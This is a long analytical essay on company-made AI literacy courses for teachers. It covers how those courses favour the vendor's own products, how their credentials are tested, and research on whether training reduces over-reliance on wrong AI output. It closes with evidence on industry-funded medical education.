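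Google's *K12 Facilitator Guide* presents checking as "talking back" to Gemini until it fixes an error. This is a useful habit, but it only helps teachers who have noticed the error. Of the 26 school and college sessions Google lists, one has a title about evaluating claims, and it is for teachers of the youngest children. Other sessions may cover checking without mentioning it in their titles.

None of the courses in the table, including Carnegie Mellon's, lists a comparison of products. The omission therefore isn't limited to companies, though companies have an extra reason to leave out such a comparison. Anthropic's course comes closest to teaching people when not to use AI, because its framework starts with deciding which tasks to delegate. The OECD and European Union's school framework goes further on this.

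### How an accurate course can still steer

A course can mislead by leaving things out. If a chatbot helps with six of a teacher's ten regular tasks and makes no difference to the other four, a course that demonstrates only the six is accurate. But the teacher never sees the tool fail to help, and would naturally conclude that it helps with most things.

Google's session plan gives the facilitator two minutes to name a "bottleneck", such as having no time to adapt texts to different reading levels, and two more to introduce the Gemini feature that solves it. A two-minute demonstration follows, then five minutes for teachers to practice on their own topics and four for the badge quiz. Google asks facilitators to describe Gemini as doing the "heavy lifting" so that teachers can concentrate on their pupils. The bottleneck is real, and Gemini probably does help with it. But because every session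 pairs a problem with a feature that solves it, none starts from a problem that Gemini can't solve or might make worse, such as pupils who stop reading the original text.

Facilitators also test each demonstration prompt the day before and keep results that are slow to generate ready in a hidden browser tab. This is normal preparation for a live talk, but the audience sees a tool that works more smoothly than it will in everyday use. Google partly corrects for this by asking facilitators to show errors and how to fix them. It also tells them to admit what they don't know and to refer people to their own institution's rules. If someone objects, the guide recommends "curious questioning" to uncover the root concern. That is kinder than arguing, but a 15-minute session leaves little time to consider whether the objector is right.

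Examples and statistics can also bias a course. OpenAI's course cites a survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation in which teachers who used AI weekly estimated that it saved them about 5.9 hours a week. The figure doesn't show whether their pupils learned more. A course on judging AI output might have used it as an exercise in reading a survey.

Even privacy advice can favour a company's own product. OpenAI tells teachers not to enter information that identifies pupils unless their school has approved the tool for it, which is good advice for any chatbot. It adds that ChatGPT for Teachers provides a secure workspace and that it does not train its models on users' data there by default. This is useful to know, but it makes OpenAI's own school product the obvious way to follow the advice. OpenAI does not tell learners whether rival products offer the same protection.

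Coursera's *Helping educators build AI confidence with OpenAI's new ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers* describes the course as helping teachers use AI as a "supportive, reliable partner". An AI literacy course ought to let learners find out for themselves whether AI is reliable, and for what.

The default tool probably matters more than any of this, because people tend to keep using whatever they practised on. Anthropic says learners can use any AI tool for its exercises, although its examples use Claude. Stanford University IT's *AI Fluency*, which lists the general course that the schoolteachers' version builds on, calls the course vendor-neutral for the same reason. The content mostly is, but most learners will presumably open the chatbot they see in the examples. In the version for educators, according to Coursera's *AI Fluency for Educators*, teachers write a reusable document that gives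 an AI the background to their teaching. They could paste it into a rival's chatbot, so it makes them less dependent on one company than a custom chatbot stored on that company's platform would.

### What each kind of test can show

The weakest credentials show only that someone finished the course. Most current badges add a multiple-choice quiz. In Google's sessions, the quiz comes right after the practice and takes about four minutes. It can show that people paid attention, but not whether they will remember the lesson in a month.

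OpenAI's Academy draws 10 to 20 questions from a bank of 50 and requires a score of 80 per cent to pass. Learners who fail can retake the test with a new selection of questions. Suppose one learner has a 90 per cent chance of answering any question correctly and another has a 70 per cent chance. On a ten-question test, the stronger learner passes 93 per cent of the time and the weaker one 38 per cent, so a single attempt separates them fairly well. With up to three attempts, the weaker learner's chance of passing rises to 76 per cent, even without further study. Retakes are a sensible way to teach because people can review what they missed, but they make the badge less informative to an employer.

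The correct answers on a multiple-choice test can also favor the seller's products. SAS, which sells data analysis software, requires an open-book test for its *AI Foundations Knowledge Badge*. The topics include unwanted bias, the risks of generative AI, and how SAS's own tools address those problems. A candidate who thinks a human reviewer would handle a particular risk better than software has no obvious way to earn credit for that view.

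Tasks inside the product come closer to real work. Some assessments in the OpenAI Certified app are role-plays, which OpenAI says may produce a score and a short AI-generated feedback summary. AI also grades some of the assignments in the teachers' course on Coursera. These methods cost little and record what people do rather than what they remember. However, an AI grader may miss the same errors as the chatbot the learner is using. If the chatbot invents a historical date and the learner accepts it, the grader may accept it too.

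AI grading can be good enough if people check it. Xiao and colleagues used an AI model to label the messages in their study, and a person checked a sample of about 10 per cent. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.71 for the messages and between 0.80 and 0.89 for the other labels. An agreement figure for OpenAI's role-play scores would help employers decide how far to trust them.

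An exam marked by an outside body removes the incentive for a company to reward its own customers. *Generative AI Foundations*, listed on the US government-sponsored careers site My Next Move, is a stand-alone exam in generative AI, its uses and its responsible management, and the site's description names no product. Practical skill is harder to test without a product, because candidates need some output to check. An examiner could address this by giving everyone the same printed answers from several chatbots, with known mistakes in them.

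### What Coursera, Credly and ETS add

OpenAI said Coursera, ETS and Credly would help ensure high standards of learning design, "psychometric rigor" and real-world impact in its certification. Psychometric rigour means, roughly, that a test consistently measures what it is supposed to measure. OpenAI did not say which of the three would do what.

Coursera hosts the courses and says it will also play a critical role in all three of the standards OpenAI listed. Credly's digital badge lets an employer confirm that OpenAI issued it to the person claiming it, but it doesn't verify how hard the course was.

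ETS, which runs the TOEFL and GRE exams, is an obvious source of expertise in testing. A testing organisation would normally try questions out on a sample of people, drop any question that strong and weak candidates answer equally well, and use the results to set a pass mark. Zhang and colleagues, for example, started with 25 questions and kept 18. If ETS does this for OpenAI, the tests should be much better than an ordinary course quiz. A published pass rate and reliability figure would show whether they are.

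The partners' involvement doesn't make the credential independent, just as ISTE+ASCD's involvement doesn't make Google's badges independent. Good psychometrics can ensure that a test accurately measures skill with ChatGPT, but the decision to test that skill rather than the ability to choose between chatbots comes before the psychometric work.

### Feeling able and being able

Zhang and colleagues found only a weak link between teachers' self-ratings and their test scores in Taiwan, across every part of AI literacy they measured. The 12 correlations between four self-rated areas and three tested ones ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even at the highest correlation, self-ratings accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in test scores.

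Some of that weakness comes from the measures, since short scales are imprecise. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. With reliabilities of about 0.7 and 0.8, the highest correlation would still rise only to about 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues found that 43 of the teachers (15 per cent) rated themselves high but scored low, while 59 (20 per cent) did the reverse. The rest rated themselves roughly accurately. These comparisons are relative, so a teacher who "overrates" ranks higher among colleagues on the self-rating than on the test.

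The results for teachers with earlier AI training are less clear. Of the 186 who had some, 75 mildly overrated themselves. Among the 102 with none, no group clearly overrated itself, though 33 teachers had a slight gap in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues still conclude that earlier learning goes with fewer extreme mismatches, partly because the only group that scored low on both measures consisted of teachers with no training. The evidence for that conclusion is thin, since they surveyed everyone only once and keen or confident teachers may have been more likely to seek out training.

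A good test score would not settle the matter either, because people may know what to check but not check it. The educators in the Carnegie Mellon course were about as well prepared as anyone is likely to be, with evaluating AI output as an explicit objective. They then had their own chatbots to evaluate. Xiao and colleagues analysed 17,407 messages from 1,740 conversations that the builders, their classmates and the eventual student or staff users had with the 214 chatbots between February 2025 and July 2026.

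The educators tested 83 per cent of the chatbots they built at least once, but the typical educator held only three test conversations. For 61 per cent of the chatbots they tested, they did all the testing in a single day, before release. They revised and retested just 14 per cent. Only about a tenth of the prompts they wrote acknowledged that a chatbot can make things up.

The builders mostly tested how their chatbots handled cooperative students. Their trials covered 91 per cent of the ordinary uses that people later made of each chatbot, but only 6 of the 23 cases of misuse, such as asking for the answer outright or getting the chatbot to write an essay. In 92 per cent of the cases where a chatbot gave away the answer, its prompt already included an instruction not to. The builders had recognised the danger and written a rule against it, so they would presumably have answered a quiz question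 about it correctly, but many had not checked that the rule worked.

Chatbots with more test conversations failed about as often in use as those with fewer, but only 36 reached outside users, too few to rule out a benefit from more testing. Three-quarters of all the chatbots' responses did what the prompt specified. Xiao and colleagues gave the educators no test before the course, so they can't tell what the course changed. Testing a chatbot for strangers is also harder than reading over one's own lesson plan. The study is still better evidence about professional habits than an end-of-course quiz, because the educators were doing real work that nobody was grading.

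### The case for company courses

Beginners need a real tool to practise on, and someone will always own that tool. Even Carnegie Mellon's educators learned on a single platform, and its template shaped what they wrote.

Short courses also reach people that a nine-week course would not. In *Our commitment to make AI training available*, Google argued that existing training often takes hours and doesn't clearly show teachers how to use what they have learned. Tens of thousands of people have enrolled in OpenAI's course, while the Carnegie Mellon pilot trained 87 people for about 36 hours each. A university course could help each person several times as much and still do less for the profession as a whole.

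People who promote short courses don't always claim that the courses are enough. Education Week covered an earlier course for teachers, which OpenAI made with the children's media group Common Sense Media in 2024. Pat Yongpradit, of the nonprofit Code.org, hoped it would make teachers want to learn more and said the worst outcome would be teachers thinking it was all the training they needed. He recommended that teachers keep comparing experiences in groups. OpenAI has since reached a similar view of its own programme. *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* says the most valuable part is giving people time to try AI on their own work, with help from colleagues and mentors.

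AI companies' courses sometimes include material the companies might have preferred to leave out. Tech & Learning's *I Took OpenAI and Common Sense Media's Free Course For Teachers* found the 2024 course unsurprisingly in favour of AI in schools. But the course also covered bias and told teachers that some versions of ChatGPT used what people typed in future training.

Some companies also bring in specialists. *Google, AI Literacy, and the Learning Sciences* (Lee, Madaio and colleagues, 2026) describes four AI literacy projects involving Google, all for students or young people rather than teachers seeking badges. Google DeepMind initially funded Experience AI and supplied case studies, but the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British computing education charity, led the writing. Its lessons for 11- to 14-year-olds cover bias, decision trees and large language models, and some need no computer.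 For the online game AI Quests, Google Research chose the subjects and managed the project, while education specialists at Stanford University directed the teaching. The specialists persuaded the team to play down technical terms and focus on how human decisions and data quality affect what an AI system does. More than 200,000 people completed quests in the first six months.

Google staff and their partners wrote this account, and they acknowledge that the companies' goals and the researchers' goals sometimes differ. They report little evidence of learning. In one project, college students in New York said they knew more about generative AI and felt more confident with it, but Zhang and colleagues found this kind of self-report unreliable. The examples also present Google favorably. The first quest uses Google's flood forecasting and the second its system for detecting an eye disease, and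 each quest ends with a video in which Google's researchers explain how they use AI responsibly.

The courses with the least product instruction tend to be those whose teaching was designed by outsiders. Anthropic's courses, for example, use a framework developed by two professors. OpenAI and Google wrote more of their own teacher training, and it stays closer to their products. A handful of courses can't establish a pattern, and companies that want a neutral course may be the ones that hire outsiders. Still, the difference suggests that buyers should ask who wrote the syllabus as well as who paid for it.

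Courses could have people practise on more than one real tool. A teacher could put the same request to two chatbots, find the mistakes in each answer and decide which one, if either, to use in class. The exercise would take perhaps ten minutes and cover most of what the syllabuses leave out.

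## Whether training helps professionals judge AI output

Comparing two chatbots' answers would give teachers practice in finding mistakes, but only an experiment could show whether they would then find more in their everyday work. Since 2023 researchers have tested several kinds of AI training on consultants, doctors, retail staff and students, though apparently never a badge course from an AI company. In the studies that measured how often people accepted wrong output, those who had learned about AI's limits still accepted a good deal of it.

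### How researchers measure reliance

Researchers can only tell that someone has relied on AI too much if they know when the AI was wrong. They therefore give people tasks with known answers, show them AI suggestions, some of them wrong, and count how people respond. Two rates describe the result:

over-reliance = wrong suggestions the person accepts ÷ all wrong suggestions

under-reliance = correct suggestions the person rejects ÷ all correct suggestions

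Someone who accepts everything the AI produces has an over-reliance rate of 100 per cent and an under-reliance rate of zero, and the rates are reversed for someone who ignores the AI. A study that reports only one of them is therefore an incomplete measure of how well people judge AI output.

These rates also count some mistakes that the AI did not cause. A teacher who would have given a pupil's answer the wrong mark anyway counts as over-reliant if the AI happens to suggest the same mark. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance. In 20 of them, people decided once without the AI and again after seeing its suggestion, so researchers can look only at cases where the person and the AI first disagreed.

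Suppose a teacher marks 40 answers alone and then sees the AI's marks. On ten answers the teacher was wrong and the AI was right, and the teacher switches to the AI's mark on six. Researchers call that share, 60 per cent, relative AI reliance. On another five the teacher was right and the AI was wrong, and the teacher keeps the original mark on four. That share, 80 per cent, is relative self-reliance.

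These experiments may understate everyday over-reliance, because having to decide first probably makes people think harder than they would if they opened the chatbot straight away. They also provide little evidence about professionals, because 20 of the 22 experiments tested novices, many of them recruited online.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions that arise in tutoring. Knowing the job helped a little when the AI labelled an answer wrongly. Tutors got the question wrong 66 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent for online participants. When the AI also gave a text explanation, the two groups no longer clearly differed.

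### Why average accuracy misleads

Sixteen of the 22 experiments reported accuracy, the share of final decisions that were right. Employers care about accuracy, but it can rise even if people become no better at judging AI output.

Suppose an AI is right on 75 of 100 cases, and a professional working alone is right on 60 per cent. The professional can't tell good suggestions from bad ones, accepts a share *a* of them and decides the remaining cases alone. Then

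correct decisions = 75*a* + 60(1 − *a*)

Before training, the professional accepts half the suggestions and gets 67.5 cases right. After a course raises acceptance to 90 per cent, the professional gets 73.5 right. The company that made the course could truthfully say that the training improved decisions. But the professional accepts 22.5 wrong suggestions, up from 12.5, and is no better at recognising them.

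A different course might teach the professional to check the AI's suggestions. If the professional then still accepts half of the correct suggestions but only a tenth of the wrong ones, accuracy is again 73.5 percent.

| Out of 100 cases | Before training | Course that raises acceptance | Course in checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct suggestions accepted | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Share of wrong suggestions accepted | 50% | 90% | 10% |
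| Correct decisions | 67.5 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 12.5 | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| Correct suggestions rejected | 37.5 | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right on only 50 cases | 55 | 51 | 67 |

In the last row, the professional moves to work that the AI does badly. Someone who learned to accept its suggestions does worse than someone without AI, who would get 60 right. Someone who learned to check does better than that. Both courses would have scored the same on an accuracy test that used the first kind of work.

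This simple example assumes that the professional does as well on the cases the AI gets wrong as on the rest, but some cases are probably hard for both. It also uses a fairly weak AI. If the AI were right on 98 cases in 100, it would be hard to do better than accepting every answer, and a professional who often overruled it would do harm. Today's best models may be that good at some tasks, but a professional still has to know which ones.

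People sometimes accept more AI advice whether it is right or wrong, as in the middle column. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. The AI combined separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, and some participants were shown both to help them judge its advice. When the two assessments agreed, these participants followed the advice more often, although the AI was no more likely to be right then. When the assessments conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change people's decisions.

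### Consultants who had a prompting overview

Training had a similar, or possibly worse, effect on management consultants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The experiment used GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The "jagged frontier" is the idea that AI can do one task well and another badly, even when both look equally hard to a person.

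About half the consultants worked on a task within GPT-4's abilities, inventing and marketing a new shoe. The other 373 had to advise a fictitious clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. They were given a spreadsheet that looked complete, but notes from interviews with managers contained details that changed the answer. The researchers had tested the case beforehand to make sure GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone just pasted in the material.

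On each task, the researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of how to prompt it.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing case: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Clothing case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Clothing case: coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Shoe task: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

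GPT-4's first answer to the clothing case was wrong, so accuracy on that case is a nearly direct measure of over-reliance. Consultants with GPT-4 did clearly worse than those without it. Among those with GPT-4, the group given the overview scored about 11 percentage points lower than those without it, but the evidence for this gap is weaker (p = 0.08). If the overview made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8 per cent of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5 per cent. Each consultant gave only one answer, so the estimate is imprecise, with a rough 95 per cent interval running from no difference to a gap of more than 20 points.

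On the shoe task, the same overview slightly improved quality, and that difference did reach significance at the 5 per cent level. A plausible explanation for both results is that the overview led consultants to use more of what GPT-4 wrote, which improved their work on the shoe task but hurt it on the clothing case. The overview group also spent less time on the clothing case, which fits this explanation, though they might have worked faster because they had learned to prompt well.

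The overview was a crash course of about 30 minutes, according to *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own account of the experiment. Trainers told consultants about good practice, showed them an example and let them try GPT-4 on a task they had just finished. They also showed consultants working on the clothing case an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and cautioned them against relying on it heavily for such work, but many still accepted GPT-4's answer to the case.

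The overview combined a warning, prompting advice and practice, and no group received only the warning, so the experiment doesn't show that warnings backfire. The prompting lesson may have raised confidence by more than the warning lowered it. Candelon and colleagues suggest overconfidence as an explanation but did not measure it. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. That fits the suggestion, but participants already differed in AI literacy, so something else about them might explain the difference.

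The consultants also wrote more convincing arguments with GPT-4, even when their recommendation was wrong. Graders who didn't know the right answer gave the AI-assisted reports higher marks for coherence. Several consultants told the researchers that they found GPT-4's reasons very convincing. A manager who sees only the report would have trouble noticing a wrong recommendation, so checking has to happen before the report is written.

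Harvard Business School funded the research. BCG supplied the consultants, helped design the tasks and collected the data. Three of the nine authors worked at BCG, which later became a pilot partner for OpenAI's AI Foundations course.

The experiment had only one task outside the frontier, and the consultants were early in their careers. A current model might well solve the clothing case. If it did, the overview that did badly in 2023 could look like good training. Dell'Acqua and colleagues say that a new model can bring any given task inside the frontier.

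### Doctors with 20 hours of AI literacy training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. It was more than 25 times as long as OpenAI's AI for Educators.

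The 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written case descriptions. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and could use their normal reference sources. The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations available to 22 randomly chosen doctors. Three doctors marked the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

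Doctors who saw only sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those who saw some flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. These scores are averages over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the three with flawed advice was about twice as large, or 28 points.

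Twenty hours of training did not remove automation bias in these doctors. The trial doesn't show whether training reduced it, because every doctor had taken the course and there was no untrained group for comparison. For example, if flawed advice lowered trained doctors' scores by 14 points, training would have prevented nearly half the damage if untrained doctors would have lost 25 points, but none of it if they would also have lost 14.

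The study had no group working without AI, so the gap between the two groups mixes two effects. Some doctors probably followed bad advice to a wrong diagnosis they would not have made alone. Others may have made the same wrong diagnosis they would have made unaided, and scored lower only because they did not receive the correct suggestion that the other group had. Only the first effect is strictly automation bias.

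The same researchers, based at the Lahore University of Management Sciences and hospitals in the city, then tried changing what doctors see alongside the AI's advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw a two-part nudge. The first part showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The second showed an accuracy rating for each recommendation, as a number and a traffic-light colour, based on the average judgment of three language models from different families.

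Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had already had AI training, so the nudge helped in addition to any benefit from the course. The nudge has an advantage over any course because it points to the doubtful recommendation while the doctor is reading it, so the doctor doesn't have to remember to be suspicious or guess when.

Doctors could also come to over-rely on a traffic light. If the checking models make the same mistake as the AI, the light will be green, and the doctor may look less closely than before. An AI company might be reluctant to let other companies' models grade its answers on its own screen. A hospital that buys the AI would probably have more success asking for this than an individual doctor would.

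### Explanations, warnings and practice

Courses could teach people about AI errors in less time than a 20-hour programme takes. The simplest way is to explain how a chatbot works and why it fails. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned high-school seniors to read such an explanation or not. The students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

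Students adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1 per cent of the time, and reading the text did not significantly reduce that. According to a summary by the University of Warwick, students who had read it also rejected more of the correct suggestions. The text may have made them more wary of suggestions in general without helping them tell which ones were wrong.

TRR 318, a German research centre, has described experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which participants sorted images with advice from an AI whose quality the researchers deliberately lowered as the task went on. Telling participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

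People may also accept bad advice because they don't care enough to check it, but money seems to solve only part of this problem. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on their questions. People working alone got 27 per cent right, while those using the model got 9 per cent, or 16 per cent when they were paid for correct answers. BCG's consultants also had bonuses and performance reviews at stake, and many still accepted GPT-4's wrong recommendation.

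Practice in checking has done better, in a study of French schoolchildren. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave pupils aged about 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop. It explained briefly how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. Pupils then discussed faults in chatbot answers, and worked in small groups on prompts about subjects unrelated to the later test. For each prompt, they:

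1. predicted whether it would get a good answer;
2. sent it to the chatbot;
3. judged the reply against what they had wanted to know;
4. revised the prompt or asked a further question if the reply fell short.

Two days later, these pupils and others who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the researchers had secretly left important information out of half the prompts so that the chatbot would give vague or incomplete answers.

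| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt with missing information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up after accepting a prompt with missing information | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average mark, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils were more critical of the bad prompts but only slightly more critical of the good ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This is roughly what a course in checking should achieve. The workshop pupils also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. Pupils without the workshop did worse when they replaced a good prompt with their own, which suggests that rejecting AI output only helps people who know what to put in its place.

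The evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial because the school assigned whole classes by timetable. The final comparison covered 116 pupils, after 27 who had attended the workshop missed the test and another 19 did not finish it. If the absent pupils were the weaker or less interested ones, the workshop would look more effective than it was. The gain in marks was modest, and the test came only two days after the workshop. Clerc and colleagues also did not test whether pupils could catch an invented fact by looking it up elsewhere, or could decide not to use AI at all.

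Pupils' ratings of their own AI use and thinking habits did not predict how they behaved or what marks they got. Taiwanese teachers' confidence similarly did not match their test scores.

The Estonian and French studies can't show that practice works better than reading, because they differed in the pupils' ages, the tasks and the kind of error. That is still a reasonable guess, because people who only read about a chatbot's faults have to work out for themselves what those faults look like in their own work, and they may not do so.

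### Operating a tool and checking its output

Training in operating an AI tool covers skills such as using its features and writing prompts that get useful answers. Training in checking covers how to tell whether an answer is right, for example by working out a rough answer beforehand or comparing a claim with a source the AI did not supply. The two overlap, since both include asking a chatbot follow-up questions. But learning to prompt well can also discourage checking, because getting better answers on most tasks gives people more reason to trust the next answer, even on a task where the tool fails.

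Two recent studies backed by AI companies tested other kinds of training. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, ran an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. All five authors work at Microsoft, and the employees used its Copilot assistant. One group had ordinary training in Copilot's interface, abilities and prompts. The other learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner", like a clever intern who needs background information and several rounds of feedback. Each employee then wrote a response to three worries about AI at the company: privacy, job losses and energy use.

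The thought-partner group averaged 18.1 points out of 20 and the group with ordinary training 17.3, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An AI model marked the documents and gave 68 per cent of them full marks, which left little room to detect an effect. In a later analysis, 77 per cent of the thought-partner group's documents got full marks, against 62 per cent of the other group's. But 55 per cent of the thought-partner group and 37 per cent of the other group handed in nothing, and allowing for the missing documents could reverse the advantage. The two groups also worked at different times of day.

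Farach and colleagues tested ways to get better documents from Copilot, and they did not plant errors to see who would catch them. The thought-partner course taught people to refine output through conversation, which may or may not make them better at noticing when it is wrong. An employee could revise a document with Copilot over ten rounds without noticing that it contains a false statistic.

Earlier the same day, the thought-partner group also had to follow a set procedure in pairs, talking through a plan on a video call and then asking Copilot to draft it from the transcript. Pairs who could work as they liked scored 15.6 out of 22, compared with 10.7 for those following the procedure. Some of the difference arose because the AI marker tended to give longer documents higher scores, and many pairs could not connect or did not follow the steps. Even so, the result did not favour Microsoft's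 own way of working with Copilot, and the company's researchers published it with a long list of its weaknesses.

The other study tested training unrelated to AI. According to OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), researchers at Bocconi University in Milan worked with OpenAI's economists on an experiment with more than 1,000 first-year students, who had to recommend ways to market the university's merchandise shop. Each student got ChatGPT, an exercise in causal reasoning, both, or neither. The exercise used a game, examples and questions to teach students to explain why a solution should work and when it might not.

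ChatGPT raised students' marks by almost a full point on a five-point scale. The reasoning exercise did not raise marks, but students who did it came up with a wider range of ideas and explained more clearly when those ideas might fail. Students who had both ChatGPT and the exercise got both benefits. The exercise taught a transferable skill. Looking for when an idea might fail also seems close to checking AI output, but the researchers did not measure whether students accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

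In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) recommend short courses in prompting an AI and checking its replies, but they did not test one. They had 179 university students spend three days studying how language models work, with or without ChatGPT. Students who were better at these skills gained most from using ChatGPT, while their grades and earlier knowledge made no difference. The students also rated their own skill with AI before the experiment, and such ratings are poor evidence of what people can do.

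The table compares the training studies by what they taught and who funded them. If the funder is unknown, the last column names the institutions that ran the study.

| Study | People | Mainly taught | Result on wrong or inadequate output | Run or funded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | Consultants | Operating, with a warning | Possibly worse than no training | Harvard Business School, with BCG |
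| *Automation Bias* | Doctors | Both | Bias remained, with no untrained group | Researchers in Lahore |
| Puppart and Aru | High-school seniors | How AI works and fails | No clear improvement | University of Tartu |
| Clerc and colleagues | Pupils aged 13–15 | Checking, with practice | Better, two days later | Inria, a French public research institute, and the University of Tübingen |
| Farach and colleagues | Retail staff | Operating, or working with AI as a partner | Not measured | Microsoft |
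| OpenAI | University students | Causal reasoning | Not measured | Bocconi University and OpenAI |

Neither of the two studies backed by an AI company measured whether people accepted wrong output. Two studies are too few to establish a pattern, and the omission may reflect that employers and universities mostly want to know whether the finished work is better. But a company that tests its training only by the quality of the finished work could produce the course in the middle column of the worked example and have no way of knowing it.

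### Company courses compared with independent ones

No published study seems to have compared how well people judge AI output after earning a company's AI credential with how well they do after independent training. Microsoft's experiment compared two courses, but both used Microsoft's product. The other experiments compared independent training with no training, or tested people who had all received the same training.

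It isn't clear whether company or independent courses would better teach professionals to judge AI output. Company courses tend to spend more time on operating the product, and the BCG result gives some reason to worry about that. But an independent course doesn't guarantee careful habits, as Carnegie Mellon's educators showed when they released chatbots they had barely tested. A company also knows before anyone else which mistakes its newest model still makes, and could build its exercises around them.

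A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could randomly assign teachers to a company's badge course, an independent course of the same length, or a waiting list. Each teacher would then judge 40 pieces of AI output, such as quiz answers and lesson summaries, ten of them containing mistakes. Half would come from the company's chatbot and half from a rival's, to show whether any skill carried over to the rival's chatbot. The researchers would report over-reliance and under-reliance separately, and repeat the test some months later.

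The mistakes should come from real chatbot answers. Errors that researchers plant may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes, which would give a wrong idea of how teachers do at work. The courses also need to be the same length. Comparing a 45-minute badge with a nine-week university course would mostly measure the effect of the extra weeks.

A manageable number of teachers, about 110 on each course, would give the researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if people accepted 50 per cent of wrong suggestions after one course and 40 per cent after the other. This assumes that each teacher judges ten wrong suggestions and that the correlation between one teacher's answers is 0.2. The BCG experiment had about 120 people in each group, but each made only one decision, so it could reliably detect only gaps of around 17 points or more.

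OpenAI could easily recruit enough volunteers from its Coursera course for teachers. It would do better to let outsiders run the trial and to agree beforehand that they can publish whatever they find.

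## How industry-funded medical education changed prescribing

No one has run that trial, so the nearest evidence on whether a seller's teaching changes professional choices comes from medicine. Drug companies have paid for doctors' continuing medical education (CME) for decades, and researchers have studied how sponsorship relates to what the courses teach and what doctors then prescribe. Doctors who go to sponsored events tend to prescribe more of the sponsor's drugs, but it is less clear how much of the difference the events cause. The better-designed studies, which mostly concern sales visits and meals rather than courses, point to a fairly small effect.

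### How a drug company comes to pay for a course

A university, hospital, medical society or education firm plans the course, and the fees doctors pay to attend may not cover the rooms, speakers and lunch. A university preparing a weekend course on high blood pressure might ask several makers of blood pressure drugs for a grant and get $40,000 from one of them. Accreditation rules leave the university in charge of the content.

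The company can still affect what doctors learn, because it chooses which applications to fund. It has a good reason to support the weekend course on blood pressure and little reason to support one on helping patients stop taking drugs they no longer need. Even if every course it funds were fair, doctors would still hear more about conditions for which a company has a new drug to sell.

Some companies plan years ahead, according to Boston Review. A company, or a firm working for it, first identifies opinion leaders, who are influential or up-and-coming specialists at teaching hospitals. It then uses continuing medical education (CME) to help prepare doctors for a new drug, compare the drug favourably with its competitors or suggest unproven uses. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates drug advertising but not CME, so course speakers can discuss things that sales representatives may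 not. Fugh-Berman (2021), in *Industry-funded medical education is always promotion*, notes that no country regulates CME as product promotion.

For-profit firms often organise the courses. Public Citizen's *Medical Education Services Suppliers* surveyed these firms and found that drug makers were, on average, 76 per cent of their clients. Public Citizen estimated that the firms provided at least a billion dollars' worth of activities a year for the industry. These firms have to please the companies that might hire them again, even if no one tells them what to teach. In 2008, after criticism of this arrangement, Pfizer cut that year's education budget from $80 million to $60 million, according to Gould's *End of the free lunch?* (2008).

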